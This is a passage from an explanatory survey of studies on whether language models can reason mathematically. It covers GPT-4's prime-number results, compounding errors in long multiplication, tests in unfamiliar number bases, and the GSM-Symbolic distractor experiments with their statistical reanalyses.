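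Despite the title, Arkoudas mostly avoided claiming a limit on what language models could ever do. He thought it implausible that one would ever reason as well as a trained engineer, but did not think anyone could rule it out in advance. The theoretical argument he found most compelling was that no algorithm, and therefore no language model, can settle every question of logic. He conceded that people can't either, and that existing programs solve many such problems well in practice. He came closest to such a claim when discussing planning, where he called it naive to expect any success from general language models "as we understand them today". In his later tests with Batzoglou, one model did very well on a proof-writing task.

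### The same 105 problems a year later

In September 2024, Davis tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model, on the questions he and Aaronson had written. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024), he reports a large improvement on all three sets.

| Question set | Points available | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
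|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis's calculations | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Davis's questions without calculation | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Aaronson's problems | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guessing would earn about 22.6 points on the second set, so GPT-4 did only moderately better than chance. Davis compared o1-preview to a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and access to Wikipedia.

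The score of 48 includes nine questions that Davis did not run. They belong to a set of twelve that ask whether three cities, taken in order, go clockwise or anticlockwise around a map. On the three he tried, o1-preview looked up the latitudes and longitudes and put them into a formula whose sign gives the direction. Davis saw that the method would work on the other nine and counted them as correct. He also suggested a harder test, a route from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth, where the formula fails because the route crosses the edge of the flat map.

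The questions and answers had been online for a year, so contamination is possible, though Davis doubted it played a large part. Most of the remaining errors involved spatial reasoning. In the eclipse questions, o1-preview answered correctly for an astronaut on the near side of the Moon, but gave the same answers for one on the far side, where the Moon blocks the view of the Earth.

### Did GPT-4 forget the prime numbers?

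In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, an older model. In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Some headlines said ChatGPT was getting stupider. Fortune (2023) reported the percentages as if the researchers had asked repeatedly about a single number, 17077.

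Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On such a test, a model that cannot recognize primes scores 100% if it always answers yes and 0% if it always answers no. They therefore tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime as well, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that GPT-4's default answer had changed and that there was no evidence it had become less able. In their view, both versions of both models were equally bad at the task.

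Chen and colleagues revised the paper in August, adding 500 composite numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is about what a model gets by always giving the same answer. The March score could come from recognizing only the easy composites. About 67% of the composites in this range are even or end in 5, so a model that called these composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for a total of about 84%. The March version correctly rejected numbers divisible by 2 or 5, but it missed 4323, which is divisible by 3. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and GPT-4 in March could probably do little more than spot the obvious composites.

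Its written steps looked more thorough than that. For 19997, the March version listed the primes it needed to check as divisors, then wrote that none divided the number, without showing any division. In *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time", Kapoor generalized about such models, saying that GPT-4 was "just mimicking reasoning, rather than actually performing that reasoning". His claim is about how the model works, and it fits the prime-number results fairly well.

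The view that the model's steps only imitated reasoning fits the second task in the revised paper much less well. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there were in short ranges, so the answer had to be a count instead of a yes or no. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. In March, GPT-4 got 27.0% right when it answered directly and 83.6% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, a larger gain than imitated steps should have produced.

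In June the same request for a chain of thought produced almost no written steps, and accuracy was 35.2%. Without the request it was 32.0%, slightly better than in March, so GPT-4 had not become worse at answering directly. Accuracy fell sharply only with a prompt that had previously made it write out its working, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what a model can do and what it does given a particular prompt. The results don't show whether the June version would have matched 83.6% if a different prompt had got it to write out the steps.

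## Long arithmetic and the case for a built-in limit, 2022 to 2024

The experts who tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 asked such varied questions that they could seldom tell why a model had failed. Other researchers used tasks such as long multiplication, which they could make longer or less familiar without changing the method. Some concluded that the models' failures came from the design of transformers.

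### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed argument of this kind. It represents a calculation as a computation graph, in which each point is a number and arrows lead to it from the numbers that produce it. To compute 7 × 49, for example, a pupil multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down 3 and carries 6. The pupil then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the carried 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. The longest path through this graph, from 9 to 63 to 6 to 34 to 343, has four steps. Longer numbers make the graph deeper, with longer paths, and wider, with more partial results to keep track of at once.

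Models did worse as the graphs grew. ChatGPT multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59% of the time, but accuracy was close to zero with two 5-digit numbers. Worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 on most sizes, though its accuracy still fell to zero on the largest. Dziri and colleagues saw the same decline on logic puzzles and on finding the largest sum from a list without using two neighbouring numbers.

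To test whether the models only lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with factors of up to 3 by 3 or 4 by 2 digits. It then got nearly all new problems of these sizes right but failed on larger ones. Training on worked steps gave the same pattern, and so did training for far longer, which cost $50,000 without the steps and $40,000 with them. Covering every product up to 5 by 5 digits would have taken 9.1 billion examples, which they estimated would cost $12 million, or $700 million with worked steps.

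### Matching familiar pieces

Dziri and colleagues argued that the models had learned to match pieces of a problem to pieces they had seen before. They first worked out which shortcuts were available. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about a digit Y of the product, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when certain input digits X are known, then

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

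The gain is 0 if X doesn't help predict Y and 1 if X fully determines Y. When two 5-digit numbers are multiplied, their last digits determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. Their first digits give a gain of 0.79 for the first digit of the product, but only 0.09 for the second. As expected from these values, models often got the first and last digits of a product right even when the answer as a whole was wrong.

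The researchers also counted how often the partial calculations in each test problem had appeared, with the same numbers, in GPT-3's fine-tuning data. Partial calculations from correctly solved problems had appeared much more often. Short calculations are both easier and more common, which could explain the difference, but the researchers compared calculations of the same depth, which partly addresses that objection.

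The written steps provide more direct evidence. When GPT-3 correctly answered 4-by-2-digit problems, a size missing from that round of training, its written steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. If it had computed its answers from those steps, most of these answers should have been wrong too. The figure may be somewhat too high, because Dziri and colleagues also counted a step as wrong if it did not appear in their own version of the graph.

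This is good evidence about how a fine-tuned GPT-3 multiplied. But Dziri and colleagues went further, writing that producing one token after another creates a fundamental difficulty, and that telling a model to write out its steps does not overcome it. Elsewhere they wrote more cautiously that transformers "may" have fundamental weaknesses, and they acknowledged that their budget and limited access to GPT-4 had restricted the tests.

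### How errors compound

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that does not depend on GPT-3. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The probability of a correct answer after n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% error rate, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a chain of 500 steps succeeds less than 1% of the time.

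When each step works on the result of the previous one, Dziri and colleagues allowed for some recovery. Let sₙ be the probability that the value is right after n steps, and let c be the probability that a step turns a wrong value back into the right one. The value is right after step n if it was right before and the model made no mistake, or if it was wrong before and the model recovered:

sₙ = (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

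As n grows, sₙ approaches c/(c + e). Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than e, since applying a rule to the wrong number rarely gives the right result. If e is 1% and c is 0.01%, long chains succeed about 1% of the time.

But a model can also recover by checking its work. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors as they happen, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If it instead goes back to old mistakes, with a 10% chance of fixing them at each further step, then c is 10% and the success rate levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

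| With an error in 1% of steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% of errors repaired at once | 90% | 37% |
| 10% chance of recovery at every later step | 91% | 91% |

A model that repairs mistakes immediately can sustain a chain ten times as long, and one that can return to old mistakes avoids the decline. The repair rates in the table are only illustrative. In practice, a model may repeat a misunderstanding when it checks its work, or make a correct step wrong.

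A small c was a fair assumption in 2023, when GPT-4 seldom recovered from an early mistake even when Arkoudas questioned it. But training can raise c, as it did in later reasoning models that check their own work. The theorem therefore sets no limit on transformers in general.

The formula doesn't fit GPT-4's multiplication results very well either. A 5-by-5-digit product takes 25 one-digit multiplications, and a 3-by-3-digit product takes 9. GPT-4 got 59% of the smaller problems right. If its errors there were independent slips, it should have got about 0.59^(25/9), or 23%, of the larger ones right. It got almost none right, so it probably was not following a correct procedure with occasional slips.

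### Familiar numbers, bases and ciphers

If models match familiar material, they should do better on inputs that are common in their training text. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50 and counted how often each first number appeared in the training text.

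With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the tenth of the numbers that were most common in the training data than on the least common tenth, although even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well on common and rare numbers.

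Part of this gap probably arises because common numbers tend to be small or round, and 10 is easier to multiply by than 87. On addition, where size and roundness matter less, GPT-J got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. The gap nearly disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. The difference of more than 20 points between 24 and 23 is harder to explain by size, though 24 has more convenient factors.

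Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of a task instead of the numbers. One of their 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a carry is worth nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 36 in base 9, a pupil first adds 5 and 6 to get eleven. That is one nine and two ones, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 1. The answer is 82, compared with 81 in base 10.

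When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It mostly interpreted the base 9 instruction correctly, since it could name the number after a given one in that base with 90% accuracy. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This points to familiarity rather than closeness to base 10, since 9 is closer to 10 than 16 is.

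The gap shrank considerably when the prompt included worked examples. With 16 examples, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9. In base 8, a single example raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. Much of the original gap therefore came from prompts that did not bring out the model's full ability, although Wu and colleagues thought that more examples would probably not remove the rest. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also conceded that people might do worse in an unfamiliar base under time pressure.

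McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, attributed such results to training models by autoregression, which means predicting the next token from the preceding text. They reasoned that a system trained this way should do better on common tasks and on questions whose answers are likely pieces of text, even when only one answer is correct.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on pairs of tasks that differ mainly in how common they are. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it was never right when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. In another test, GPT-4 decoded messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Its accuracy was 82% for a shift of one place and 76% for three, but 2% for two. Shifts of one and three are common in writing about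 ciphers, and differences in difficulty would not explain why accuracy was so much lower for two.

For shifts of 13, accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming any of these tasks was impossible for language models. They predicted only which versions a model would get wrong more often, if it made mistakes at all.

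Their prediction held in a weaker form when it was first tested on a reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave several of the same tasks to o1-preview. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. The model scored 100% on the common task of forming a word from the first letters of a list of words, and 99.9% on the rarer version that uses the second letters. GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%, respectively.

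Such high scores could have hidden a remaining advantage on common tasks, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On the ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also produced more hidden reasoning for rare ciphers and for words formed from second letters than for the common versions, even where its accuracy was the same.

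At least some small reasoning models still have trouble with arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that R1-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, solved none of a set of 4-digit multiplications in base 7 when given one attempt at each, and 26% when given 32.

### What written steps change

A single pass through a transformer's layers allows only a fixed number of sequential rounds of calculation. Someone tracking a ball under one of five cups through a list of swaps between cups updates the ball's position after each swap. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that no fixed number of a transformer's rounds is enough for lists of every length. But if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

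Feng and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2023 for arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, like those that Saxton and colleagues' networks handled poorly. They kept the numbers small by discarding multiples of a fixed prime. If the same belief is correct, a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot evaluate arbitrarily long expressions in one pass. A transformer of fixed size can evaluate them if it writes out the intermediate results.

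Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much computational power intermediate steps add to a transformer. They add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the number can grow as a fixed power of the length, such as its square, an idealized transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in similarly bounded time. Each token the model writes adds another pass through its layers, so proofs about a single pass do not apply to a model that shows its working.

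These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on worked steps, and it still failed on larger multiplication problems even though it wrote out its steps.

Multiplication is an odd example of an architectural limit, since Dziri and colleagues noted that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, from the University of Chicago, describes small models, with 2 to 12 layers, that scored under 1% on 4-by-4-digit products after standard training. The researchers then gave the 2-layer model an extra training signal that taught it to store and carry intermediate values, and it reached 99% without training on written steps. A 2-layer transformer could therefore represent a solution that standard training had failed to find.

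Some researchers still attribute failures to the architecture. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses "fundamental" for failures that are usually intrinsic to the design of language models, although it also attributes several of them to the training objective. The multiplication results suggest that telling these causes apart requires changing the training while keeping the architecture fixed.

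### Long sums and products in 2025 and 2026

Later models multiply much longer numbers. *Are LLMs any good at mental math?*, an informal test of seven multiplication problems, found in 2025 that models averaged 96% on 12 × 12 but 10% on 1,234,567 × 8,901,234. No model was marked correct on the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, but the programming language JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit result in the answer key, so a correct answer would have been marked wrong.

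The June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math* (2025), which uses the same products, corrects the answer key. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven products right on all five attempts. The seven-digit product is better evidence of progress than the hardest one, which is a well-known curiosity that a model could have memorized. The test also doesn't establish whether any model ran code. Smaller models still struggle with carries. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, became less accurate at multiplying two- to four-digit numbers as the number of carries increased.

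A larger study shows that the compounding formula can still describe real errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer, with 100 random sums for each length. Every model without code execution, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Other prompts did not help significantly.

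Most mistakes were of two kinds. In some, the model shifted the digits of one number sideways before adding. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted them by three places, which may reflect how long numbers are split into tokens. Others occurred at what Bie and colleagues call close carries, where the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These carries are hard to get right when the model writes only the answer, because it writes the leftmost digit first but carries start from the right.

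Errors at close carries were largely independent, so the chance of getting n close carries right was about (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate for each. In random sums, 19% of columns are close carries, so adding two 100-digit numbers involves about 19 of them. If p were 5%, about 38% of such sums (0.95¹⁹) would have none of these errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, usually by writing a short Python program to add the numbers. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't use the program or because it copied the result incorrectly.

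## Reworded problems and irrelevant facts, 2023 to 2024

Long multiplication and unfamiliar number bases test whether a model can carry out a procedure. Other researchers kept the arithmetic fairly easy and changed the text around it. Most started from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems by Cobbe and colleagues. By 2024 the best models scored about 95% on it. A model that could really solve such problems should hardly be affected by a new name, a new number or an irrelevant fact.

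### One extra sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems, just before the question. In one problem, a bar of soap costs Maria $8 and lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The researchers added that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. OpenAI's Codex had solved the original problem but now answered $96, as if Maria needed a new bar every month.

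Shi and colleagues varied the added sentences to produce GSM-IC, a benchmark of 58,052 questions, and tested models on 4,000 of them. With chain-of-thought prompting, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Part of this drop comes from how they chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, whereas Codex solved only 60.3% of GSM8K problems in general with the same prompt. Codex had probably solved some of the 100 original problems by luck, and would have missed a few of them in any new wording.

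Comparing the altered questions with each other avoids this difficulty. Codex scored 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, but 63.1% when it was related to the story, so it was evidently worse at ignoring sentences that seemed relevant. Whether the irrelevant number was similar in size to the others in the problem mattered much less.

Shi and colleagues also counted how many problems a model solved in every altered version. Codex did so for 6% of the problems with chain-of-thought prompting and 18% with the best basic prompt. These figures make the model look worse than it was, because each problem had about 40 versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right for only 13% of the problems (0.95⁴⁰).

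Simple remedies helped. Telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4% to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the questions, at least one of the 20 attempts was right. Shi and colleagues still called distractibility a fundamental limitation, although they cited psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and adults less accurate. Their results suggest that Codex could solve most of the problems but did not do so on every attempt.

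### A template for Sophie's toys

In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published a larger test, *GSM-Symbolic*, which received millions of views online. They suspected that models had seen GSM8K questions in training, so they turned 100 of the questions into templates that could generate new ones.

In one of the originals, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The first three numbers add up to 48, so the answer is 62 − 48 = 14.

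To make the template, the researchers replaced Sophie, the nephew and each number with a blank, and listed the values that could fill it. There could be 5 to 100 blocks, and likewise for animals and rings. The tube could hold 85 to 200 balls, and the total could be 100 to 500. One condition kept the story consistent:

blocks + animals + rings + balls = total

A program then filled in the blanks at random and worked out the answer. One possible version has 47 blocks, 68 animals, 29 rings and 275 toys in total. The method is the same as before: 47 + 68 + 29 = 144, and 275 − 144 = 131.

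For the hardest part of the test, the researchers added what they called a "No-Op", a statement that seems relevant but requires no operation. A No-Op version of Sophie's problem might mention that 7 of the bouncy balls are slightly smaller than the rest. The answer is still 131, but a model that subtracts the smaller balls gets 124.

GSM-Symbolic also made some questions harder by adding clauses that change the answer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. The second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

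Each template produced 50 questions, which made 50 sets of 100. The researchers tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The prompt contained eight solved examples with their reasoning. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | No-Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
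| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names and numbers had little effect on the strongest models' scores. Several small models' scores fell more and varied from one set of 100 problems to the next. Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Adding irrelevant clauses sharply lowered the small models' scores but had no clear effect on o1-preview's.

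The No-Op statements lowered every model's score. Phi-3-mini's fell the most, to 65.7 points below its score on the full GSM8K test. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". They were more cautious in the paper's conclusion, writing that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

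An appendix to GSM-Symbolic comes closer to claiming a limit on language models' reasoning. Fine-tuning a small model, Phi-3.5, on questions with one added clause did not improve its performance on questions with two, and the paper suggests from this that more training data would not help language models reason better. But the paper's results for o1-preview point the other way. That model scored 94.0% on questions with two added clauses, and the paper suggests that better training data might partly explain the score.

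### Chance and larger numbers

The variation between sets was no greater than chance would produce. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov explained this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR. If a model has the same probability p of solving each of N questions, the number it solves varies from set to set with

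standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p))

For Gemma2-9b-it, with N = 100 and p = 0.791, the binomial formula predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 questions. The best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. Apple reported a standard deviation of only 3.0. Real scores vary less than the formula predicts because questions differ in difficulty, and those that a model nearly always solves or nearly always misses add little variation.

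In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who truly understands a question should solve it whatever names it contains, so they did not expect a true reasoner's results to vary like coin tosses. This reasonably describes an ideal reasoner. But a model that works problems out and sometimes makes mistakes would also give varying results, so the variation is not evidence that a model is copying familiar steps.

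To examine the drop in average scores, Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's scores on the original and renumbered questions. They found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. Two of these four results look like copying errors. Apple reported exactly the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, for the basic and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-7b, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b have the same problem.

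However, 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop, because a score of 87% on them has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. When Ivanova and colleagues considered seven models together, one from each family, they did find weak evidence of a general decline.

Some of that decline probably came from harder arithmetic. Sophie's tube originally held 14 balls, but the template allows no fewer than 85, so it could never have produced the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in plain addition. From this they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three calculations in the Sophie template correctly 82.1% of the time, or 86.6% if the numbers stayed close to the originals. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8b-instruct they estimated a difference of less than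 a point, and its score did not drop. They analysed only one template this way, though.

Apple's researchers had checked the arithmetic too, and thought arithmetic errors could not explain much. They extracted the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the renumbered questions. In a problem with four calculations, this would lower the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%, which is about 2 of the 8 points the model lost. With two clauses added, 97.1% of the equations were still correct. Even a solution with eight calculations would then be free of arithmetic errors 79% of the time, but Gemma2-9b-it solved only 41.8% of these questions, so it must usually have gone wrong in deciding what to calculate.

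A larger reanalysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), reran 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the original and renumbered questions. The new questions also contained larger numbers overall, and the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight once the analysis accounted for this.

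They then rewrote the solved examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. Some versions presented the examples as Python functions, so that a computer did the arithmetic. With these prompts, the effect disappeared for the small model Phi-2, which suggests that it had set up the problems correctly but made arithmetic errors. Another small model, Gemma-2b, did better when the examples first listed the given quantities, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to.

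For two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than that they were repeating patterns learned in training. This fits one of Apple's results, in which Gemma2-9b-it scored 88.6% when only the names changed, 83.1% when only the numbers changed, and 79.1% when both changed. Larger numbers cannot explain the 4-point drop from 83.1% to 79.1%, because the numbers had changed in both cases.

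The claim that models replicate familiar steps therefore has some support for a few small models. The renumbered questions don't support it for GPT-4o, whose score hardly changed on them.

### Did the extra facts matter?

The No-Op results are much stronger statistically. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on these questions than on the originals, and called this the most interesting part of the paper.

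The drop is harder to explain. If models simply copied steps, showing them the right steps should have helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, with different numbers and no irrelevant fact, so a model only had to repeat the calculation. Phi-3-medium's score rose only from 29.4% to 30.2%, and Llama3-8b-instruct also hardly improved. Two weaker models improved much more, with Mistral-7b rising from 16.2% to 62.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the better models' lack of improvement as a sign of deeper problems with reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that it might equally be a sign that these models are bad at matching patterns.

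Another explanation is that the models treated the extra fact as relevant. People don't usually mention that five kiwis are small unless it matters, and school problems seldom contain useless numbers. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have interpreted the question as a request to exclude them.

A replication in March 2026 tested this idea with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had never released its No-Op questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant but plausible statement for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. On the 945 questions left after they removed malformed ones, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as Apple had found.

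The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.5, label each distractor as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It labelled only 117 of the 945 (12%) as irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the three models scored between 0 and 2 points below their normal accuracy, a difference that chance could explain. The GPT-4o version dated from August 2024, before Apple published its paper, so later progress cannot explain its better result.

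Some of the rejected distractors were clearly faulty. In one, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as 2 points each instead of 3, which should change his total. A model that took this into account would have been right but marked wrong under the answer key. One accepted distractor was a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase.

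The replication has several weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the distractors and was also one of the models tested. A second auditor, also an Opus model, accepted 36% of them instead of 12%. The researchers measured the agreement between the two auditors with

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The auditors' agreement was poor, with a κ of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Still, the drop was indistinguishable from zero whichever auditor chose the questions.

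The audit may also have selected easy questions. If a language model can tell that a fact is irrelevant, other language models probably can too, and the subtle distractors that might have fooled them would have been the most likely to be labelled ambiguous. Human auditors would have been a better check. With 117 questions and accuracy around 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the test could have missed a small effect.

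The result also doesn't show that most of Apple's questions were ambiguous. A similar drop on another set of questions makes that plausible, but the few examples that Apple published are mixed. In one, Liam buys school supplies at prices given as current, with the added detail that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is hard to see as a sensible reading of the question. In another, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the task is to find how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and got $39. That is wrong on a literal reading, but the mistake is easier to understand because "if" makes the donation sound like a condition.

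GPT-4o's score of 63.1% therefore probably reflects both real mistakes and reasonable readings that didn't match the answer key. Nobody outside Apple can work out how much each contributed without seeing the questions. Ivanova and colleagues suggested telling the models that some information might be irrelevant, as Shi and colleagues had done with Codex. A model that failed only because it assumed every fact mattered should improve a great deal with such a warning.

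### Other changes of wording

A model can fail on a problem even when it contains no distractor. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), by Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues, tested models on a very short problem in which Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. The paper reported a dramatic breakdown on this problem in all the leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Control problems of a similar form ruled out simple trouble with reading the sentences or the numbers.

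This shows that a model with a high benchmark score could still fail an easy question, as Davis and Aaronson had already found with the eclipse problems. It is weaker evidence that models' reasoning breaks down in general, since it comes from variations on one short problem that the researchers chose because models found it hard.

How much accuracy a model loses on a changed problem also depends on whether the original method still works. Suppose a question asks for the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11. This equals (x − 3)² + 2, so the answer is 2. If 14 replaces 11, the same method gives the new answer, 5. If the original question instead requires x to be at least 5, the method still gives 2, but the correct answer is 6. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests these two kinds of change separately on hard problems from the MATH benchmark. Models, including o1-mini, lost much more accuracy when the original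 method no longer worked.

A model that fails only when a change to the problem breaks the original method has learned more than specific answers, since it can apply the method to new numbers. It may not routinely check whether the method fits. But changes that break the method often make a problem harder for people too, so even a model that did check would make some of the extra errors.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs that show which quantities depend on which others. They could then add distractors in controlled amounts, without relying on anyone's opinion about whether a fact is relevant. Distractors still significantly affected the models they tested, which sometimes chose the wrong quantities to calculate and also made more arithmetic errors. This counts against the view that distractors mislead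 models only when the question is ambiguous.

Yang and colleagues also found that training on problems with strong distractors made models more accurate, even on problems unlike those in the training set. At least part of the weakness therefore came from what the models had learned, which further training could change.

The wording of the prompt can affect results as much as the wording of the problem. When Długosz and colleagues rephrased the solved examples in the prompt without changing the mathematics, Llama3-8b became much less accurate and often gave no answer. They also cite research from 2024 to 2026 in which changes as small as letter case greatly altered models' answers, apparently in large models as well as small ones. Their own experiments covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from Apple's original list.

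## Test questions in the training data, 2024 to 2025

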